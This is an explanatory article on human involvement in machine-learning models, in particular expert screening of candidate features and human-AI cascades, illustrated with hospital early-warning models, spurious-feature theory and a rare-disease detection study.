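# Expert screening of model features and cascaded human-AI decisions

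## Where people can be placed in a machine-learning system

Machine learning means deriving a prediction rule from past examples instead of writing it by hand. Designers can place people at different points in this process. In an expert screen, people who know the field review a model's proposed inputs and remove those they distrust before training begins. In a cascade, a model and a person decide in sequence, each settling some cases and passing on the rest. Both designs assume that people and statistical models are good at different things. Psychologists have been collecting evidence on that assumption since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical with statistical prediction.

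### From hospital records to an alarm

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and many hospitals run early-warning systems to find them sooner. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trained one such system, eCARTv5, on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*).

The developers derived 97 features from the measurements, laboratory results and nursing entries in the electronic health record. A feature is one input variable, such as the patient's age or highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. It is called a candidate feature until someone accepts it for the model. Some features describe the patient's body and others describe what the staff did. Blood-gas and lactate results do both, because clinicians tend to order these tests only for patients who are already getting worse. The developers therefore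 treated these results as expired after 24 hours.

Each past example also needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label records whether the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care. During training, an algorithm adjusts the prediction rule until its outputs fit the labels. eCARTv5's algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In use, the model produces a score from 0 to 100 whenever a new observation enters the record, and a score of 93 or more counts as moderate risk.

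A score has no effect until someone acts on it. Duke University Hospital runs a separate deterioration model, with software that pages the charge nurse of a response team. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the message gives the patient's record number, bed and risk category, and the time of the calculation.

Four quantities describe how well such alarms work:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here the share of scores that a deterioration follows within 24 hours.
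- Sensitivity is the share of those true positives that the system catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of true negatives that the system wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

At the threshold of 93, Churpek and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 51.8% and a precision of 9.0%. Suppose that deterioration follows 100 of 10,000 scores, a base rate of 1%. The system then catches 52 of the 100 and raises about 576 alarms, of which about 524 are false. The false-positive rate is only 5.3% of the 9,900 scores not followed by deterioration, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false. If the base rate were 10%, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, about half of the alarms would be right. The share of false alarms that reviewers face therefore depends heavily on how rare the event is.

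The developers then tried the model at 21 hospitals in three health systems in other states. Black patients made up 14% of admissions at these hospitals, compared with 32% in the training data, and sepsis was more common (36% compared with 27%). One health system also more often lacked entries for a nursing scale that the model uses. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Accuracy on new cases from the training setting is called in-domain accuracy, as opposed to out-of-domain accuracy, which is measured on cases from a different setting. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 expected by chance. The model's AUROC in the three new health systems ranged from 0.807 to 0.872.

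### Four places for a person

Surveys of the field cut the process up in different ways. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, follow the life cycle of a model, from preparing data through building features and training to assessing the result. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, separate work on the data from intervention in training and from the design of whole systems. For the hospital model, four places come out of this:

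- On the features, before training. A physician reads the list of candidates and strikes out the time of day, for instance, because she thinks it reflects staffing and not illness.
- On the model's reasons, during training. The physician sees which features drive the predictions of a half-finished model, and the developers change the training so that the model leans less on those she objects to.
- On the finished model. A committee compares versions, checks the results for different groups of patients, and approves a model or turns it down.
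- On single cases, at decision time. A nurse receives an alarm, looks at the patient, and either calls a doctor or dismisses the alarm.

The two designs covered here, the expert screen and the cascade, both have a person reject part of what an automated step produced. In the expert screen, a physician deletes some of the features generated by a pipeline. In the cascade, a nurse reviews single cases and dismisses some of the model's alarms. Deleting features cannot supply one that nobody proposed, and a nurse who sees only the alarms cannot help a patient for whom no alarm sounded.

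When a physician deletes a feature from a model, every later prediction changes, and the physician may never find out whether the deletion helped. A nurse who dismisses an alarm affects only one patient and will often know by the next day how that patient fared.

The developers of eCARTv5 kept all 97 features, reasoning that selecting variables can lower the accuracy of tree-based algorithms. Anyone who proposes expert screening for this kind of model has to answer that objection.

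### Screening, selecting, labelling and inventing

Software can also choose features, and it usually does so by looking at the data alone. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, divide the methods into three kinds:

- Filter methods pick features before training and independently of the model, for example by ranking them on their correlation with the label.
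- Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best.
- Embedded methods select during training itself, as a decision tree does when it splits on some features and never on others.

All three favour features that predict the label in the data at hand. An expert screen adds a judgement from outside the data about what a feature means and how it came to be recorded. Projects can combine the two. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (2021) fitted 200 regression models, each on a random 75% of the data, and kept only the variables that at least 150 of the models had selected. Reviewers with clinical knowledge then checked whether each remaining variable was physiologically nonsensical, a duplicate, or something that no treatment could change. Only the first is a reason to doubt the link between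 the variable and the outcome.

Users may like an expert's involvement in a model whether or not it improves the model. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment with 216 people. Participants preferred models whose features an expert and an algorithm had chosen together, but those who received such a model followed its advice no more than other participants followed theirs.

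Labelling differs from screening features because people who label data supply the answers, for example by marking which photographs show a tumour, and leave the inputs alone. Inventing features also differs from screening, because it makes the list of features longer. Guyon and Elisseeff begin their checklist for practitioners by asking whether they have domain knowledge. They advise those who do to construct better features, and do not mention deleting bad ones at that step. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Flock, in which crowd workers suggest predictive features and an algorithm weights them. By their account, this worked better than machine learning alone.

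### Dawes's division of labour

Flock follows an approach that the psychologist Robyn Dawes set out decades earlier. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it, so they should choose the variables and let a formula combine them.

The formula is a linear model, a weighted sum of the variables:

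prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a proper linear model, a statistical procedure fits the weights w to past outcomes. In an improper one, the weights are guessed, drawn at random, or all set equal. Dawes collected five studies in which people and formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same variables. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect. For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan fixed only the sign of each weight in advance and averaged the results of 10,000 draws.

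| What was to be predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
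| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Dawes gave a mathematical reason why mere adding goes so far. Take M variables on a common scale, each with a positive correlation rᵢ to the outcome, and let r̄ be their average correlation with one another. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

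If three variables each correlate at .30 with the outcome, and not at all with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at .52. If they correlate at .50 with one another, the sum correlates with the outcome at only .37. The sum's accuracy therefore depends mostly on choosing variables that predict the outcome in the right direction and do not duplicate one another, and Dawes left that choice to people.

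His most direct evidence on choosing and coding is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict it.

The argument rests on several premises:

- The experts know which variables matter and in which direction each one points.
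- The relationships are conditionally monotone: a higher value of a variable goes with a higher value of the outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. Experts may recode a variable to make this true.
- For the case in favour of equal weights, data are scarce. Dawes put the need at up to 15 or 20 observations per variable before fitted weights do better on new cases.

The table is consistent with the point about scarcity. Fitted weights performed clearly better on the personality test, which had 11 scores and 861 patients, while equal weights performed slightly better in the study of grades, which had 10 variables and 90 students.

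The premise about choosing variables has much less support than the claim about combining them. Judges and formulas in the five studies worked from the same variables, so the comparison measures how well each combined them. None of the studies compared variables chosen by experts with variables chosen in some other way. Dawes was also writing about people who pick a few variables and code them carefully, which is a different task from removing items from a long list produced by a pipeline.

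A variable's relationship to the outcome is not always monotone. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a case in which two variables are each useless alone but together separate the classes well, because the outcome depends on whether the two agree. A linear model can't capture this pattern, but a decision tree can. A person who judges variables one at a time would probably delete both.

Early-warning scores began as something close to a Dawes model. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (2026) describes the first chart, from 1997, on which nurses converted five vital signs into points and added them up. Clinicians' knowledge of how vital signs relate to bad outcomes guided later changes to such scores, according to *Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality* (2023). In the eCARTv5 validation,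 the National Early Warning Score, a widely used descendant, had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.834 for the machine-learned model. Adding up points for a few expert-chosen signs thus came fairly close to the machine-learned model. That model had more features, a different algorithm and a very large training set, and the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

It is also not obvious which features an expert should trust. NEJM Journal Watch reports a randomised trial in 74 hospital units of a warning system based on nurses' documentation rather than physiological measurements. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The trial tested the system as a whole, so it does not show what any single feature contributed, but it counts against a simple rule of keeping physiological features and deleting features that reflect staff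 behaviour.

### Predictors fixed in advance

According to *Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* (2021), medical researchers should ideally use subject knowledge or a thorough literature review to define a model's candidate inputs, called predictors, before the study starts. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) adds that they should choose the predictors without looking at how each one relates to the outcome in their own data. The predictors need not be causes of the outcome.

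A model with too many inputs for its data overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample and then predicts poorly for new patients. If researchers test 100 meaningless variables at the usual 5% significance level, about five will pass by chance, and a procedure that selects whatever correlates will select those five. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events (such as deaths) per variable, counting every variable the researchers started with. By this rule, a model with six coefficients needs 60 events, as *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model when there are few events* (2015) illustrates. The threshold is not absolute, and *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* (2026) points to a later framework that also accounts for the model's expected performance and how frequent the outcome is.

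In practice, researchers have often let the data select the variables instead. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* (Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 236 regression models for the course of COVID-19, in which 196 used data-driven selection, typically going from 28 candidates down to 6. The paper set out to test guidance that advises against such selection at ten or fewer events per variable. Small studies still rely on subject knowledge. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) had data on 55 infections and restricted its ten candidates to clinically relevant variables.

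This reason weakens as data grow. The training records of eCARTv5 contain 32,320 transfers to intensive care, more than 330 for each of its 97 features, so chance correlations are a minor worry. But a large sample does not solve the problem of spurious features, which predict the outcome in the training data through a link that may not hold where hospitals use the model. If doctors at the training hospitals order a test only for patients who already look ill, test orders will be linked to the outcome no matter how many records are collected.

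## What makes a feature spurious, and what deleting it does

If doctors order a test mainly for patients who already look ill, whether the test order counts as a spurious feature depends on the definition. Researchers use at least three definitions, often without distinguishing them, and these have different implications for what an expert should delete.

### Three definitions

- A feature is spurious if it does not cause the outcome. This is the usual meaning in statistics. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates it with the tide, which is correlated with the amount of light at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, because the phase of the moon accounts for the relationship.
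- A feature is spurious if its link to the outcome varies between settings. Formally, a set of features V is invariant if P(Y | V), the distribution of the outcome Y among cases with the same values of V, is identical in every setting. A feature that breaks this invariance is spurious whatever its causal role.
- A feature is illegitimate if it leaks the answer. A leak carries the outcome itself and will not be available, or will not mean the same, when someone needs a real prediction. Suppose that a hospital database keeps only each patient's latest bed number. In old records, a bed in intensive care then identifies everyone who moved there, which is what an early-warning model should predict. At the time of a real prediction, the patient is still in a bed on the ward.

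Testing a model on more records from the same database does not expose a leak, because those records also contain values entered after the time of prediction. Someone who knows when staff enter each value can spot the leak. The remedy is to delete the feature or replace it with its value at the time of prediction.

Published definitions often mix these ideas. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts with correlations that do not imply causation, then describes the relationship as coincidental or confounded by an outside variable. A coincidental correlation will probably disappear in new data, but a confounded one can last as long as the outside variable keeps affecting both correlated variables. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images, counts a feature as non-causal only if neither the feature nor the class causes the other. It calls the feature spurious once a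 classifier treats it as a sign of the class, and adds that relying on such a feature is not always harmful, since people use context too.

### Asthma, an X-ray marker and a fever

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma case, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One algorithm, which produced readable rules, returned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health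 Care*, the abstract of a talk on the same case, states that asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

Asthma is not spurious under the causal definition, because it affects the risk of death both through the lungs and through the care it prompts. It is also not a leak, since staff know a patient's history at admission. But its link to a low death rate is unstable, because a hospital that used the model to send asthmatics home would take away the treatment that produced that rate. Using the model would itself cause the distribution shift.

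Deleting the feature only partly solves the problem. A model without it gives an asthmatic roughly the same risk as a similar patient without asthma, which is less wrong than a reduced risk but still too low. Caruana and colleagues used an additive model, in which each feature contributes its own visible term to a risk score, and proposed either removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. The expert would have to choose the size of the increase, because the records include few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

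The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers did not deploy them. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted the additive model to 9,847 of the patients, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They again suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was the reason, and called for further investigation before anyone edited those terms.

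The same data also reflected how staff recorded test results. They entered blood urea nitrogen as 0 when they had not run the test or had assumed the result was normal, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients with a 0. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors rarely order the test for people who appear healthy. The missing result helps predict risk, but only where doctors follow the same habit.

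Suppose a hospital with many pneumonia patients prints its own marker on its X-rays, and the training set mixes these with X-rays from a hospital with few such patients. The marker predicts pneumonia without causing it, and the link disappears when the model moves to a third hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such a correlation induced, because it comes from how someone assembled the dataset, and gives the example of a signature on pictures of birds. It distinguishes induced correlations from those that already exist in the world, such as the one between water birds and watery backgrounds. The marker is a leak only if staff add it after they know the diagnosis. Even when it is not a leak, deleting it discards useful information at the two original hospitals, where it is evidence of where the patient is being treated and so of how likely pneumonia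 is.

A fever caused by an infection is harder to classify. Under a strict causal definition it would be spurious, because it does not cause the infection, but doctors routinely use fever to diagnose infections. The definition in *Spawrious* does not count it as spurious, because the outcome causes the feature. The link between fever and infection is stable as long as the body responds in the same way, but it can weaken in a hospital where patients usually take fever-reducing drugs before anyone measures their temperature.

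| Feature | Not a cause of the outcome | Link varies between settings | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of asthma, predicting death from pneumonia | No, it is a cause | Yes, with the care that asthmatics receive | No |
| Hospital's marker, predicting pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Only if staff add it after the diagnosis |
| Fever, predicting infection | Yes, unless the definition exempts effects | Only if treatment or measurement differs | Only if staff record it after the prediction is due |
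| Tide, predicting light at night | Yes | Probably not | No |

An expert who deletes every feature that is not a cause would therefore keep asthma and delete the fever, but most doctors would want the opposite from these two models.

### The argument for keeping only causes

There is nevertheless a serious argument for deleting non-causes when a model has to work in new settings. It has three premises:

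1. The mechanism that leads from the causes to the outcome is the same in the new setting.
2. The model has access to all the causes.
3. The shift in the other features may be large.

Given these premises, a model that uses only the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. Write C for the causes, X for the remaining features and 𝒫 for the set of settings that could occur. The result is then

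f_causal minimises, over all rules f, the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(C, X))²]

A minimax prediction rule is one whose average squared error in its worst setting is as small as possible. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version of this minimax result for any invariant set of features, of which the full set of causes is the standard example.

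In outline, the proof assumes Y = f(C) + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ² that is independent of the causes C. A model that predicts f(C) has an error of σ² in every setting, however much X changes. In one possible setting, X is unrelated to everything else. Any rule that also uses X has an error of at least σ² there, so its worst-case error is at least σ².

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) breaks the first premise into two conditions. A new setting must not act directly on the outcome, and it must not change the mechanism between the features and the outcome. It may change the features by any amount. Nobody can confirm in advance that a new setting meets these conditions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that researchers can test invariance across their training settings but not in a setting from which they have no data.

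The third premise matters because minimax reasoning guards against the worst setting on the list. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that when shifts are bounded, a rule that also uses non-causes can have a lower worst-case error than the causal rule. But if the real shift falls outside the set that the designers planned for, that rule can do worse than the causal one.

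Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a case like the fever, with a feature Z = γY + noise, where γ is the strength of the symptom and varies randomly between settings. If γ varies around zero, so that Z rises with Y in some settings and falls with it in others, a model without Z does better on average in new settings. If γ varies around another value, as it presumably would for a real symptom, deleting Z helps on average only if γ varies enough between settings.

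The premise that usually fails is that the data include all the causes. Hospital records contain what someone measured, and they often lack causes such as the severity of an illness or the quality of the nursing. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) list limits on data collection, privacy rules and measurement error as common reasons. They also use hidden causes to explain why, in a test on 16 prediction tasks, models with all features did better than models with causes only.

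To see what goes wrong, split the causes into observed ones, C_s, and unobserved ones, U. The relationship that a model can use in setting e is an average over the values of U:

P_e(Y | C_s) = ∫ P(Y | C_s, U) P_e(U | C_s) dU

The mechanism P(Y | C_s, U) may be the same everywhere, but its average over U changes if U is distributed differently in the new setting. For example, asthma predicts survival partly because it predicts the care a patient will receive, which is a cause of survival that is missing from the model at admission.

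Reddy and colleagues simulated an extreme version, in which a hidden variable affects both the feature and the outcome and has a different average in each setting. The outcome rose with the feature within every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data predicted that it would fall as the feature rose. Three methods designed to find stable relationships gave similar results. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions in new settings.

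The minimax result can hold even when there are hidden variables. Christiansen and colleagues allow for them, provided that shifts do not change the hidden variables and at least one possible shift makes the features independent of them. The optimal rule then describes the true effect of the features on the outcome, but an ordinary regression on the observed causes does not generally recover it.

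### A worked example with one missing cause

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use an example small enough to work by hand:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y

X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Both C₁ and C₂ cause Y, but the data contain only C₂ and X. X does not cause Y, so an expert who deletes non-causes would remove it. In a hospital, C₁ could be a state of the body that nobody measures directly, and X could be a laboratory value that depends on it.

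Suppose first that developers fit the models on plenty of unshifted data. With C₂ alone, the best prediction is C₂ itself. This leaves C₁ + ε_Y unexplained, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

With both features, the model can compute X + C₂ = C₁ + ε_X, a noisy measurement of the missing cause C₁. Because C₁ and ε_X have equal variance, the best estimate of C₁ is half of this sum. The prediction becomes C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, or 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. Its error is C₁/2 − ε_X/2 + ε_Y, which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

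The same two models then meet a new setting:

| What changes | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X | Should X go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| X gains noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 | Only if d² is above 2 |
| C₂ gains noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The mean of C₁ moves by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 | No |

Added noise in X enters the prediction with a weight of one half, so it adds a quarter of its variance to the error. Noise in C₂ does no harm, because it enters X with the opposite sign and cancels in the sum X + C₂. When the mean of C₁ shifts, the model without X misses the entire shift, while the model with X captures half of it. With d = 2, the error is 6 without X and 2.5 with it. Deleting the non-cause is therefore most harmful when the hidden cause shifts, which is also a change people might hope a purely causal model would handle.

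Zuo and Wang instead fitted their models on data pooled from training settings that already included such shifts. The figures change with the weight b that the fitted model gives to X. If the mean of C₁ stays at its training average, deleting X helps when d² exceeds 2/b − 2, which is 2 when b is 0.5 and 6 when b is 0.25. In their simulations, as in the table, the model without X did better only when noise was added to X.

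A designer who worries that X will become noisy can reduce its weight instead of deleting it. If the added variance is at most D and nothing else shifts, a weight of 1/(2 + D) minimizes the worst-case error, at 2 − 1/(2 + D). For D = 8, the weight is 0.1 and the error is 1.9, slightly below the 2 that deletion gives. Deletion is optimal only in the limit as D goes to infinity.

The invariance definition works poorly here. If the mean of C₁ differs between settings, so does the average of Y among cases with the same C₂, and C₂ fails the test even though it is a genuine cause. Every set containing C₂, X or both also fails. Zuo and Wang note that a method that requires invariance would fall back on predicting the overall average, which in every setting of their example is worse than using C₂.

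They propose choosing the features separately for each setting, based on the inputs observed there before any outcomes are known. In the example, X normally has a variance of 3, so a variance above 5 would suggest deleting it. This works if the extra variance comes from noise in X. But the variance of X also rises if the hidden cause C₁ becomes more variable. If noise in X raises the variance to 7, deleting X reduces the error from 2.5 to 2. If greater variation in C₁ raises it to 7, deleting X increases the error from 2.5 to 6. The observed inputs look identical in both cases, and Zuo and Wang show in general that no summary of them can settle such a choice. Someone who knows that the laboratory has just changed its equipment could settle it, but this is a different kind of knowledge from knowing what causes Y.

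### How a deleted feature returns

Suppose that an expert does delete the right feature. Other features may still carry its information, and the model will use them. For a linear model, the omitted-variable formula gives the size of the effect. Let D be the deleted feature and Z one that remains. The full model is

Y = a + bZ + cD + error

and D is itself related to Z:

D = g + hZ + remainder

Substituting the expression for D into the full model gives Z a coefficient of b + ch instead of b. The extra term, ch, is zero only if D has no weight in the full model or if D and Z are uncorrelated.

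In an invented example, asthma lowers a linear risk score by 0.4, and an inhaler prescription has no weight of its own. If asthma is 80 percentage points more common among patients with the prescription, retraining the model without asthma gives the prescription a weight of 0 + (−0.4 × 0.8) = −0.32. The prescription now carries most of the misleading pattern, and a reviewer may find it less suspicious than asthma. In the real pneumonia data, wheezing and chronic lung disease could replace asthma in the same way.

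Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining their model would change its remaining terms. Setting the asthma term to zero in a finished additive model avoids this, because the other terms keep the weights they had while asthma was present. An expert screen takes place before training, so the model can learn to rely on proxies for the deleted features. Reviewers can delete the proxies as well, but each deletion also discards whatever else that proxy measured.

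Deleting a feature can shift its influence onto a correlated feature, but this is not always harmful. In Zuo and Wang's example, the full model gives C₂ a weight of 1.5 and X a weight of 0.5, and a regression of X on C₂ has a slope of −1. Deleting X therefore changes C₂'s weight to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is its true effect. The new weight is correct because C₂ is unrelated to the hidden cause. Zuo and Wang note that when an observed cause is correlated with a hidden one, its weight partly reflects the hidden cause. A model restricted to causes can thus still contain an unstable link.

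### When the deleted feature adds no information

Both the missing cause and the returning proxy involve information that the other features do not fully replace. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that deleting a spurious feature can do damage even when the other features contain all of its information. In their theoretical model, the remaining features determine the outcome exactly, and the spurious feature is a combination of them. Deletion does damage because there are fewer training examples than features, so many rules fit the data perfectly. Training chooses the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, and deleting a feature changes which rule that is.

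Their simplest case has a single training example. The true relationship is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Because z₂ is zero, the example contains no information about how z₂ affects y.

- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂.
- With s, the procedure splits the work and predicts z₁ + s, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². Because s contains z₂, this amounts to 2z₁ + αz₂.

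The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with s is closer to the truth whenever α lies between 0 and 4. If α is −1, the model without s is closer. Khani and Liang's general result has the same form. Deleting s hurts when its relationship to the outcome is similar in the parts of the data that the training examples cover and miss, and its weight is not too large. The effect also depends on how much new cases vary in the uncovered part. A reviewer therefore can't predict the effect of a deletion from the correlation between the feature and the outcome, even when the dataset is balanced so that the two are unrelated.

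They then ran experiments with models trained on 500 to 1,000 labelled examples. In photographs of celebrities, the models had to predict whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group of photographs | Share of the data | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
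| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the feature lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised it by almost 26 points for people who wore only earrings. Overall accuracy depends on how common each group is. If all four groups were equally large in a new setting, so that wearing earrings was no longer correlated with wearing lipstick, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the same two models would average 73.3% with the feature and 77.6% without it.

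Overall accuracy also fell in the other two experiments, from 92.7% to 92.1% on pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit usually matched the first, and from 90.1% to 89.0% on online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The features deleted from the comments were identity words such as "gay" or "black". Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Khani and Liang attribute part of the loss to comments whose toxicity depends on the group they mention, which a model can't identify once the word is deleted. They also found biased ratings, such as a toxic label on a comment that only described a user as gay.

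Deletion did protect the models against changes in the deleted feature itself. Khani and Liang counted a model as correct on a photograph only if it gave the right answer for every possible value of the earrings feature. On this measure, the model with the feature scored 66.7%, while the model without it stayed at 82.5%.

Deleting one spurious feature can make a model more vulnerable to another. In a second pair of models, both used earrings and one also used hair colour. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wore only earrings, the group that the earrings feature misleads most. The theory explains this drop, because deleting one of two overlapping spurious features raises the weight on the other. An expert who finds only one of them may therefore leave the model more dependent on the other.

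Khani and Liang also tested a way to recover some of the lost accuracy. They trained a model with the spurious feature, used it to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a second model without the feature on the original and new labels. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy, close to the original 83.5%, and changes to the earrings feature could not affect it. The method gave no large gain on the comments.

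In the digit experiment, the difference between models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew. This kind of damage is probably small for a system like eCARTv5, with 97 features and hundreds of thousands of admissions. But more records of the same kind do not supply a missing cause or stop a proxy from taking over a deleted feature's weight.

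## How an expert screen of candidate features is carried out

Experts screen candidate features after the features are generated and before the model is trained. Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues (2020) describe one such screen in detail in *Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning*. They searched the records of 204,413 patients at Oregon Health & Science University for people who might have undiagnosed acute hepatic porphyria, a rare metabolic disease that causes attacks of abdominal pain and nerve problems. Doctors often miss it for years. The team read the charts of 47 patients with the relevant diagnosis code, confirmed the disease in 30, and used those 30 as positive examples. They labeled all other patients negative, even though they were looking for undiagnosed cases among them.

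### From medical records to a readable list

Software generated the candidates by turning each entry in a structured field, such as a drug or a diagnosis code, into a feature and splitting the free-text notes into single words and pairs of words. The value of a feature was the number of times the entry occurred in the patient's record.

This produced far too many features for anyone to read, so Cohen and colleagues ranked them. They tested each feature separately against the diagnosis. For each type of document, they kept the 100 features with the highest odds ratios, which measure how much the odds of disease rise with the feature. A feature also had to be significant at the 1% level and occur in at least four of the 30 confirmed patients. Several hundred features remained.

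Ranking candidate features by how strongly each is associated with the outcome shortens the list, but it also puts features that leak the outcome at the top. For example, the treatment for a disease predicts its diagnosis better than most other features do. The ranking can also hide features that are useful only in combination with others.

The ranking also affects how reliable the later accuracy figures are. Cohen and colleagues ranked the features on all the patients and then measured accuracy by cross-validation, training repeatedly on one part of the data and testing on the rest. The ranking had already used the test patients' data, so the measured accuracy is probably too high. Software can avoid this by repeating the ranking within each training part, but a physician will not review several hundred features ten times. An unbiased test therefore requires setting some patients aside before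 the expert sees any outcome data.

Pipelines also produce near-duplicate features, such as the same blood test in two units. If an expert deletes one and overlooks the other, the model can shift the deleted feature's weight to the one that remains. Grouping the duplicates and having the expert judge the group is safer. Software should not simply keep the highest-scoring member. *Active preference-based optimization for human-in-the-loop feature selection* (2022) points out that correlated features often yield several subsets with similar scores, but a specialist would not regard these subsets as equivalent, and they may differ in how much they cost to collect.

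### What the expert sees and has to decide

Cohen and colleagues screened their list twice. In the first pass, they removed features that named the disease, drugs such as hematin that treat it, and laboratory codes for porphyria tests. About 200 features remained. This pass required little specialist knowledge because the features could be identified by name.

In the second pass, after the team had chosen an algorithm, a clinical expert discussed the features the model gave weight to, and the team removed any directly connected to the disease. One was cimetidine, a common drug for stomach acid. A specialist at the hospital prescribed it for porphyria based on published case reports, so it had a high weight in the early models. Nobody could have recognised this leak from the drug's name alone. The final model had 141 features, down from about 200. The paper describes the second pass as removing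 "a few features", which does not account for the whole drop.

To catch a case like cimetidine, a reviewer needs more than a column heading:

- The name of the feature and the field it comes from. Cohen and colleagues labelled every feature with its source, so that a diagnosis in the list of current problems stayed separate from the same words in a note.
- The definition, including the period it covers and what a zero or a blank means. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, a zero for blood urea nitrogen could mean that nobody had run the test.
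- When staff enter the value, and what prompts them to do so.
- How many patients have the feature, and whether that share differs between hospitals or years.
- A few real records. Among 100 high-scoring patients whose notes contained "porph", doctors had suspected porphyria in only 31. In 30 others, the word came from standard paperwork for liver transplants.

The wording of the question also affects which features the reviewer deletes. Cohen and colleagues asked whether a feature was directly connected to the diagnosis, mention or treatment of porphyria. Frequent urine testing passed this screen and became one of the strongest predictors. The team attributed this to frequent emergency visits and hospital stays, so the feature partly reflects what staff do. A reviewer asked whether the link would hold at a hospital with different testing habits might have objected to it. But the team had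 good reason to keep it, because they hoped to find people with repeated unexplained visits.

The finished model had an AUROC of 0.775. A clinically trained reviewer then read the records of the 100 highest-scoring patients whose charts didn't mention porphyria, and judged that a test was likely indicated for four and possibly indicated for 18. The reviewer was judging symptoms, because nobody had yet tested the patients.

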